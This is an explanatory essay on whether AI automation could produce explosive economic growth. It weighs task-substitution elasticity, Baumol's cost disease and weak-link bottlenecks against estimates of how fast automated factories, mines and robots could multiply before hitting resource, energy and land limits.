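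AI has done much better where checking is easy. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch among AI's recent results in mathematics, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Parts of AI research are also easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself, from fairly vague instructions. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in the company's work between major breakthroughs. Choosing which breakthrough to attempt is harder to evaluate, and the tests give little reason to think AI can do it yet.

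Estimating $f_S$ directly would require a list of everything AI researchers do, weighted by the time each task takes. Epoch AI has published a first list of more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Anthropic has sorted its work into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli couldn't use them because the company released only totals. Both cover research at AI companies, but in Davidson and colleagues' condition, one percentage point of automation in hardware research counts as much as five in software research.

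## Does Baumol's cost disease hold growth down however good AI gets?

The low thresholds for an explosion that Davidson and colleagues calculate depend on σ being 1, but many economists think σ is well below that. If they are right, total output depends mostly on the tasks that improve slowly, and progress on other tasks adds less and less. The economist William Baumol described this problem in 1967, using live music as an example.

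### Musicians and factory workers

Five musicians playing a half-hour horn quintet use two and a half hours of labour. They can't use less without playing too fast or leaving someone out. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce more each year, and their wages rise. Concert halls must then pay musicians more, or some will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also affects teaching, nursing and other services in which productivity rises slowly.

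To see the effect on growth, suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, people spend half their income on each, and σ between goods and care is 0.5. Factory workers become more productive, but care workers never do.

| Productivity of factory workers | Goods' share of spending | Real income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 24% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 |

When factory workers are a hundred times as productive, people consume 18 times as many goods. But goods are now so cheap that they take only 9% of spending, and 41 of the 50 factory workers have moved into care. Further progress in the factories adds little to income, which can never exceed four times its starting level.

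If factory productivity kept rising by 10% a year, annual growth in total output would fall from almost 5% to 2.3% after 24 years and 0.9% after 48.

### Computing's share of income

Computers are the best modern test, because no other important product has improved so fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US private business income earned by computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

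Computing's share fell, as it should if σ is below 1, but this series is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose computing became a hundred times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, the share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.2%. It actually fell to 3.0%, which would imply a σ of about 0.92 if nothing else had changed. Jones and Tonetti's reading therefore requires new uses to have offset most of the effect of the lower price on the share. That is plausible, since computers took over a lot of work in those years, but the series alone can't show how large that offset was. The data also come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

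### A race between automation and falling prices

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build both effects into one model. Machines do a share *f* of tasks and people do the rest, with σ below 1. The division of income between them is

$$\frac{\text{machines' share}}{\text{workers' share}} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

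Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but accumulating more capital per worker lowers it, because automated goods become cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and the fraction of tasks automated (*f*) rises from 50% to 60%, the two effects cancel when capital per worker rises 2.25-fold.

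This race could explain why more than a century of automation has left growth so steady. In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, σ is 1, and automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Neither rose much in the United States during most of the twentieth century. With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues show that both can stay constant while machines take over nearly everything. If machines take over a constant fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth is

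$$\text{growth} = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

For example, if *x* is 1% a year and σ is 0.5, the economy grows by 2% a year. In one simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive.

An economy could therefore go from 50% automation to 99% without growing any faster. But the result depends on the pace of automation, and Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough to predict whether automation will outpace falling prices.

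### How much would free software or free thinking add?

Jones and Tonetti call essential but slowly improving tasks "weak links". Michael Kremer developed an influential theory of weak links, which he named after the O-ring, a cheap rubber seal. When an O-ring failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the whole spacecraft was destroyed, however well its other parts worked.

To find out how much weak links matter, Jones and Tonetti imagine that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $X_1$ be the output of the improved tasks and $X_0$ the output of the others. With $q = (1-\sigma)/\sigma$, total output follows

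$$Y^{-q} = aX_0^{-q} + bX_1^{-q}$$

where *a* and *b* measure the importance of each group. In a competitive market, the improved tasks' share of GDP before the change is $s = bX_1^{-q}/Y^{-q}$, so the first term on the right equals $(1-s)Y^{-q}$. When $X_1$ becomes infinite, the second term falls to zero, because its exponent is negative. New output therefore satisfies $Y_{new}^{-q} = (1-s)Y^{-q}$, which gives

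$$\frac{Y_{new}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work people could do remotely on a computer, so *s* is one-third. The last column of the table adds a possibility that their formula leaves out.

| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work | Same, if displaced workers take physical jobs |
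|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited free thinking would raise GDP by only 19% (they give 18%). That is less than nine years of growth at today's 2% rate. When σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it treats displaced office workers as producing nothing. If they moved to physical jobs, they would double the labour there. Even with no extra equipment, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would rise from 19% to 48%, assuming they were as good at the work as the people already doing it. Cunningham (2025) gives bounds on the effect of faster work that allow for workers changing tasks. If AI makes a third of working time ten times as productive, total output rises by at least 43%, even when every task is needed in fixed proportions, because workers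 can spend the time they save on the other tasks. The upper bound is tenfold, which applies if tasks can perfectly replace one another.

The choice of σ matters just as much. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes a version of Jones's calculation in that journal. In that version, cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives a gain of 19% if σ is 0.2, 35% if it is 0.3 and 100% if it is 0.5.

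### What if people always do the last 5%?

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If such work accounts for 5% of the economy and everything else becomes free and unlimited, then under the formula output rises 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3, 20-fold when it is 0.5 and almost 1,100-fold when it is 0.7. Output stays finite in every case, and after the gain is complete, growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

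The gain is larger if people can change jobs. With a σ of 0.3, moving all workers and their equipment into the last 5% of tasks multiplies output by another 20, for a total gain of about 72-fold. At 30% growth a year, output would take 16 years to rise that much. Permanent human bottlenecks would therefore cap output and eventually end rapid growth, but they could allow many years of explosive growth first. If most people couldn't do the remaining jobs, the bottlenecks would allow very little explosive growth at a σ of 0.3.

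### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on US productivity since 1950. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This leads to a simple formula for productivity growth:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{machines' advantage}$$

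The baseline includes improvement in people's own abilities and all other sources of TFP growth, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and the machines' advantage is how many percentage points faster they improve each year than people do. For US private business, the baseline is at most −0.1% a year, $s_K$ averages 0.35 and the advantage is at least 3.6 points. These give TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

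Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. The tasks already automated would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so machines would have contributed almost nothing to further growth. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is 28% for agriculture over almost the same period. For industries where they freeze automation in 1987, it ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

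These results depend on knowing how many tasks machines did in each decade, and no official statistics record that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and then estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business, the estimated automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

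If the true rate were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving hardly any evidence that automation drove growth. The estimates have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti wrote that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The 87% figure comes from the March version, in which they still warn that the numbers may change.

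### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, output funds research, and new ideas lead to more automation. They simulate the economy from 2020 onward under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, machines everywhere keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in business as a whole. In the other, they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry, where the advantage was 9.5 points.

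| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

On the slower path, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. For 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people always do the last 3%. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep the last 3%. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% as a plausible rate for people to improve.

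They also simulate a cautious scenario in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth then depends on Φ, a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1 and population grows by 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by Φ/(1 − Φ) percent a year. They estimate that Φ is 0.95 if past patterns continue, which gives 19% growth, far above today's rate, though only after a very long time.

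That long-run figure is very sensitive to small errors in Φ. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9% growth, and 0.97 would give 32%. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. The near-term forecast is more stable. It keeps growth below 3% until after 2075 in the March version and changes little in later slides by Jones.

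In the computer scenario, Φ is about 2. A simple hyperbolic equation with that value and the same starting growth would reach infinity in 23 years, while the full model takes almost 40, partly because weak links slow it down. This scenario is Jones and Tonetti's version of a radical break with the past, but it starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, so it has already failed to describe the 2020s. If such a break happens, it will come later than in their scenario. It could also be sharper, since they based the scenario's speed on computer manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, before modern AI.

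### Is σ really that low?

Jones and Tonetti take their σ of 0.3 from a review of published estimates by Gechert and colleagues. They also cite Oberfield and Raval, who find values of 0.5 to 0.7, and Young, who finds 0.4 to 0.5. These studies measure how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Replacing labour with capital should be easier than replacing one task with another, because firms can also give more tasks to machines when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks.

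Their argument holds for a fixed list of tasks, but people can change which tasks they do. Today, most people who want to hear a quintet play a recording, which gives them much of what they wanted without new labour from the musicians. Similarly, AI might not need to rewire an old building if robots could put up a new one cheaply. Over decades, such changes could make σ higher than it appears in data on ordinary changes in wages and prices.

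Replacements could also become harder as automation goes on. In the pandemic, offices moved meetings and paperwork online within weeks, but nurses and builders could not work from home. If people make the easy replacements first, σ could start high and later fall below 1. Nobody has seen half the economy's tasks become a thousand times cheaper while the rest stayed the same, so we can't infer from past data what σ would be then. A forecast with a constant σ of 0.3 may be too pessimistic, but published estimates so far give little support for a value of 1.

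Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that inventors can aim at the bottlenecks. When everything else becomes cheap, the remaining human tasks take a larger share of spending, so a machine that could do one of them would be worth more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, higher wages encourage firms to automate, but researchers can't concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, because all new ideas go into a common pool that improves machines at every task. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey concedes that pointing out omissions is much easier than building a better model, and high rewards don't guarantee that a task can be automated. Even so, both omissions probably make the simulated acceleration too slow.

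### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. The growth formula in Aghion and colleagues' model implies, roughly, that 30% growth would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3, or 12% if it is 0.5. The share of tasks left to people would then halve about every four or five years. ChatGPT estimates that this share has halved about every 41 years since 1950, and about every 17 years in the computer industry.

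Explosive growth would therefore require automation to be about ten times as fast as in the past. Tadepalli's figures suggest that AI's abilities may be growing at least that quickly in AI research. But those figures come from software tasks with clear measures of success, and being able to do a task is only the first step toward automating it. The formula also assumes that investment can supply enough machines for every newly automated task.

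In a July 2026 reply to Jones, the blogger at Bayesian Investor disagrees with him mainly about the pace of automation. The blogger expects robots to match ordinary workers by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which uses a σ of 0.2, growth reaches only 13% by then. The blogger also argues that σ for human work stops mattering once machines can do all of it. This is correct, and it holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes when the last human weak links disappear.

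The disagreement is therefore about dates. The blogger bases the early date on AI's rapid progress in cognitive tests and on signs that robots are learning dexterity. Progress on a test doesn't show that a robot can care for a dementia patient, and the blogger accepts that energy and other physical limits will slow growth after human labour stops being the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017 and their data for business as a whole end in 2023, so their slower scenario assumes that recent AI hasn't changed the trend.

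### Does growth need every kind of work?

Economic growth may not need all the work that people do today. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a "bottleneck" if output can keep rising only when the amount of that work also rises or its value increases without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that this group includes crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

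Restrepo then assumes that AI can do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until it was worth paying for the computing power to do more of it. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may keep doing it. In Fortune's (2026) summary of his conclusion, most jobs aren't important enough to be worth replacing.

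In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If computing power grew by 30% a year, so would the economy. Growth wouldn't become infinite, even with AI doing scientific research, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and leaves out any feedback from output to new chips.

The result also removes the cause of Baumol's cost disease. In Baumol's example, musicians' pay rises because other employers keep offering higher wages. In Restrepo's economy, no employer pays a worker more than a computer would cost for the same job, so wages stop rising even though output continues to grow. Human services can then stay a small part of the economy without holding back the rest, unless people insist on ever more of them.

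This describes where the economy ends up but not how soon it gets there. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and the human brain's at between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, all the world's computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Erdil and Besiroglu's upper estimate was far higher, at 100 million, but even that is a small fraction of the world's workforce.

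### What if physical work stays hard?

Restrepo's conclusion requires that every bottleneck task can be done with a finite amount of computing power. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether this holds for physical work. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard to automate. If some essential physical task can never be automated, people will keep doing it and keep earning a share of income, however much computing power there is.

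Physical bottlenecks of this kind don't necessarily prevent fast growth. Bara gives cognitive and physical work equal weight and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, at 1. Under those assumptions, output would grow by 10% a year if computing power grew by 20% a year, even if people did all the physical work forever and neither their numbers nor their productivity grew. At a σ of 0.5, growth would instead fade to zero as physical work became scarcer relative to everything else. Moravec's paradox makes human bottlenecks more likely to last, but their effect on growth still depends on σ.

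Bara also works through a case in which physical work can be automated, but a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

The 80-year gap depends on the ratio between the computing needs of physical and cognitive tasks and on how fast computing power grows, and both are uncertain. Bara cites ranges for those needs that imply a ratio anywhere from one hundred to ten million, and the example uses the largest. With a ratio of one hundred, the gap would be 23 years. Computing power has also recently grown much faster than the example's 22% a year. If it continued to grow 3.75-fold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' figures, the gap would shrink to about 12 years at the largest ratio and less than four at the smallest, though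 investment can't keep growing that fast for long. None of these estimates includes the time needed to build the robots.

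## How fast could factories, mines and robots multiply?

If machines could do every job, including the physical ones, the economy would no longer run short of workers. It would still need factories, mines, power stations and robots, and it could only build more of these with the ones it already had. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could expand. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which physical capital can grow if all output goes into making more of it.

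### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. In a year, one machine can either make a tonne of steel or turn a tonne of steel into a new machine. If the economy has 100 machines, its stock grows fastest with 50 in each industry. They make 50 tonnes of steel and 50 new machines, so the stock grows by 50% a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, it grows by 40%.

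Growth is slower if the machines start in the wrong places. With 90 in the factories and 10 in the steelworks, the steelworks can supply only enough steel for 10 new machines in the first year. If machines can't move between industries, the new ones should all go to the steelworks until the two industries are about equal. If no machines wear out, the total number then grows by 10%, 18%, 31% and 47% in the first four years and by 50% a year after that.

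With many industries, the calculation becomes

$$(I - M - D)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *M* gives the materials that each industry uses per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the stock of capital it needs. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every output above zero, and its *g* is the Von Neumann growth rate.

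### What American industry implies

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), solved this equation with US government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder found that if labour were free, physical output could double in 1.1 years at current operating hours, or in about 10 months if plants ran day and night. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

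Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because it reinvests so little. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. He says they don't invest more because extra factories would have no one to run them.

Robots and computers add less to the cost than one might expect. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Using a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, he puts the data centre cost at about $3,300 per worker replaced. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, output would still double in about 18 months. That test doesn't cover the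 full uncertainty, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more realistic assumptions, with his continuously compounded rates converted to yearly growth.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth per year | Doubling time |
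|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and plants run day and night | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 120% | 11 months |
| Mines and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 101% | 12 months |
| New capital takes time to build | 80% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

The growth rate in the last row is only a little above the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, and it would be 26% if plants kept their present hours. These figures also measure physical output, which Binder doesn't convert into GDP because prices would change so much.

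### Metals, oil and electricity

Most copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper again as people have mined in all of history. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would bring the poorest ore in use down to 0.37% and raise the capital needed per tonne by 40%.

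If the capital stock grew to ten times today's, the copper content of mined ore would fall to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them would take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would barely slow the first few doublings.

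Oil would run short much sooner, because people burn most of it. Producers could recover about 1.5 trillion more barrels. With present methods, doubling the capital stock would use between 0.7 and 1 trillion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would use at least 2.5 trillion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last even longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

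The alternative is to electrify, which takes more capital. Binder calculates a doubling time of about 18 months for an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the prices forecast for 2030, and about 17 months for one powered by nuclear. Both figures leave out construction delays and consumption.

Four hours of battery storage won't last through the night. Solar panels without batteries give a doubling time of 12 months, and four hours of storage raises that to about 18 months. If each further four hours added another six months, twelve hours of storage would bring the doubling time to about two and a half years. Factories could shut down at night instead, but they would lose the benefit of running around the clock.

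The third row of the table allows for a much smaller energy cost than this. With the delays and saving behaviour from the last two rows, the version with four-hour batteries grows only about 22% a year. A clean, automated economy using today's technology might not quite reach 30% if people consumed a sizeable share of the output.

### Construction delays and saving

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the cost of waiting rises with the growth rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder shows this with an economy that has only one kind of capital:

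$$g = a e^{-g\tau}$$

Here *a* is the growth rate without delays and *τ* is the average delay in years. If *a* is 0.79, as in the second row of the table, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.49. Making capital ten times as productive would then only a little more than triple growth, to about 1.6. Better technology therefore makes delays a more serious limit, unless it also shortens them.

Builders finished Tesla's Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay before those materials become productive is about half the construction time. Binder's table assumes a delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If the average delay for structures were two years, output would take about 17 months to double, ignoring depletion and consumption.

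Consumption has a larger effect. In the last row of the table, people reinvest a little over half of what they could. Binder thinks that competition would push countries to reinvest more, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of an equally productive rival that reinvested half. That is plausible for rivals in an arms race, but a country without such a threat might consume more.

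### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy is like the example with too few steelworks. It has plenty of shops, offices and houses but makes few of the machines it would need to expand quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how long it would take to correct this imbalance if a planner directed all investment and never let consumption fall below today's level.

The machinery and metals industries could double their output within months, because they are a small part of the economy and other industries could supply what they need. Energy would be the slowest essential industry to grow. If half of output went into investment and new capital took half a year to come into use, energy production would double after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3, an average growth rate of 17% and then 35% a year. By this measure, the economy would pass the 30% threshold only after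 its first doubling.

Even 17% would be faster than past industrial booms. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. According to a forum comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's capital stock grew at about 13%. These countries are an imperfect guide to an automated economy because they could copy technology from abroad but still needed people to run the machines.

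Binder's planner also starts with full automation. In reality, builders and investors would need time to learn how to use the new machines, though industry might have adapted by the time AI could do every job. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely one is. That is fair, because the calculations assume the automation on which everything else depends.

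### Could the doublings get faster?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots take over physical work, and eventually extremely small machines build things atom by atom. They guess that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, because ordinary workers would become as productive as the best ones, firms would be better organised, and former office workers would take physical jobs. Their estimate doesn't explicitly account for the equipment the extra workers would need.

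For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 from $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Running factories day and night under AI management could halve that time. The result agrees with Binder's, but the two aren't independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the method.

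Robots would also become cheaper as factories made more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses solar panels as a guide, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in the total ever built would cut their price by more than 97%.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take half a year each, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. They use animals as a guide to the practical limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

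Cheaper robots would not remove every delay. Concrete would still have to harden, and chip factories would still need time to reduce defects. Binder looked for faster methods, using only technology that exists or once did, and estimated a doubling time of four to eight months. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, and it could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It could also return to some older methods that need less capital, since the Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 as firms used more capital to save labour. Most of these gains are much less certain than the basic calculation.

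### A test from the data-centre boom

These estimates assume that industries can expand together. In the data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026, spending suddenly jumped in one area. USC's *DRAM Deficit* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from an estimated $360 billion in 2025.

According to S&P Global's *Data center investment moves macro needle*, spending on data-centre construction rose to almost four times its 2021 level, which means growth of at least 30% a year before adjusting for inflation. But spending on other structures hardly changed. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, reports a concern that data centres could make it harder to build housing. One sector can grow explosively partly by drawing workers and materials from others, which the whole economy can't do.

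The supply of memory chips responded much more slowly. NAND Research's *Memory & NAND Flash Crisis* (2026) reports that contract prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers were on course to meet only about 60% of demand through 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted in Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that price rises linked to AI, including those for software, raised overall US inflation.

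New factories take years to add much output. Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* quotes an executive at the memory maker Micron on its new plant in Idaho. Micron had broken ground three years earlier and expected to open the plant in mid-2027. It didn't expect meaningful output until 2028, after installing tools and testing the chips, which is about five years after breaking ground. A Deloitte forecast reported in GamesBeat's *RAMageddon* has new supply arriving even later, in 2029 or 2030.

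The shortage was partly deliberate, as IDC (2026) describes manufacturers limiting their capacity after earlier boom-and-bust cycles. They can do this because there are few of them. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) puts the combined share of Samsung and SK Hynix at about 70% of the world's DRAM. Firms that expected demand to keep doubling might add capacity much sooner.

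Still, more spending alone couldn't increase the supply of memory within a year or two. Chipmaking equipment is a similar problem, since one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. The industry must expand the factories that make chipmaking equipment before it can build more chip factories.

A five-year wait for chip factories would do little harm to an economy that was already growing steadily. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, so the planner could start building the factories years ahead at little extra cost. The wait matters far more at the beginning, before any of those factories exist. Binder leaves order backlogs for turbines and transformers out of his delays because they reflect queues instead of building time. That is reasonable once every industry is growing at the same rate, but queues are to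 be expected during the transition.

### Mines, power lines and building sites

A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, including exploration and permits. In Binder's model, a delay of *τ* years multiplies the capital that an industry effectively needs by about $e^{g\tau}$, where *g* is the annual growth rate, because that capital could have been multiplying elsewhere. Suppose metal mines took ten years to build, with an average delay of five. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, they would effectively need about 20 times as much capital. Binder's sensitivity figures imply that this would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to 14.

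Slow mines therefore wouldn't cap steady growth. They are a bigger problem for the estimate that metal output could initially double within months, because existing mines and scrap would have to supply nearly all the extra metal for years.

Connecting a new power station to the grid can also take years. Some data centres avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, and automated factories could do the same. But energy is already the slowest part of the transition. Binder finds that if all new capital is delayed by a full year and saving is lower, energy production takes almost seven years to double, or about 11% growth a year.

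American builders produce less per hour of work than they did around 1970, which raises a different doubt about how fast factories could multiply. Low output per hour would matter less if robots were cheap, because growth would then depend on the materials, equipment and time each building takes. But some causes of the decline, such as one-off designs and awkward sites, would affect robots too.

### Land

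Investment cannot create much more land. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, a hundredfold increase in capital lowers output per unit of capital by only about a fifth. The example assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and capital is 1. If σ is lower, the limited supply of land caps output, however much capital is added.

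| σ between land and capital | Output after capital grows 100-fold | Fall in output per unit of capital | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 times | 21% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 83% | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 96% | 3.6 times |

A σ of 0.3 would end growth after fewer than two doublings, even though land initially earned only 5% of income. That seems too pessimistic for industry as a whole, because firms can build upwards or move to cheaper places. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. But much of the rest is farmland or forest that people would want to keep, and building factories in deserts would not provide more houses near city centres.

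### How many doublings are left?

Even if every industry expands smoothly, growth would eventually meet physical limits. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear power released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the earth absorbs, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C, before feedbacks such as melting ice. Solar power adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight it collects would have warmed the ground anyway, but the supply of sunlight is limited.

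The table assumes that the use of each resource grows in proportion to output, and uses the 26-month doubling time from Binder's last row. The land and sunlight figures are based on Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates.

| Limit | Possible expansion | Doublings | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil | 2 to 4 times | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Natural gas | 8 to 10 times | About 3 | 7 |
| Copper ore near the 0.1% barrier | 10 times | 3.3 | 7 |
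| Nuclear heat warms the planet by 0.7°C | 30 times | 5 | 11 |
| Built-up land covers all habitable land | 67 times | 6 | 13 |
| Energy use equals all available sunlight | 1,100 times | 10 | 22 |

Oil and copper have substitutes, so running short of them would be more likely to slow growth than stop it. The later limits are harder to avoid without using far less land and energy per unit of output, or moving industry into space.

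Even large errors in estimates of the physical limits would barely change when growth reached them. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the sunlight reaching the earth is more than four times Erdil and Besiroglu's, but the difference adds only about two doublings, or less than five years. On Davidson and Hadshar's figures, a twentieth of the sunlight could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, or about 12,000 for every person alive. Ten doublings would take more than 230 years at today's growth of 3% a year, but only 26 years at 30%. The physical limits would therefore allow a few decades of explosive growth on earth, but not a century.

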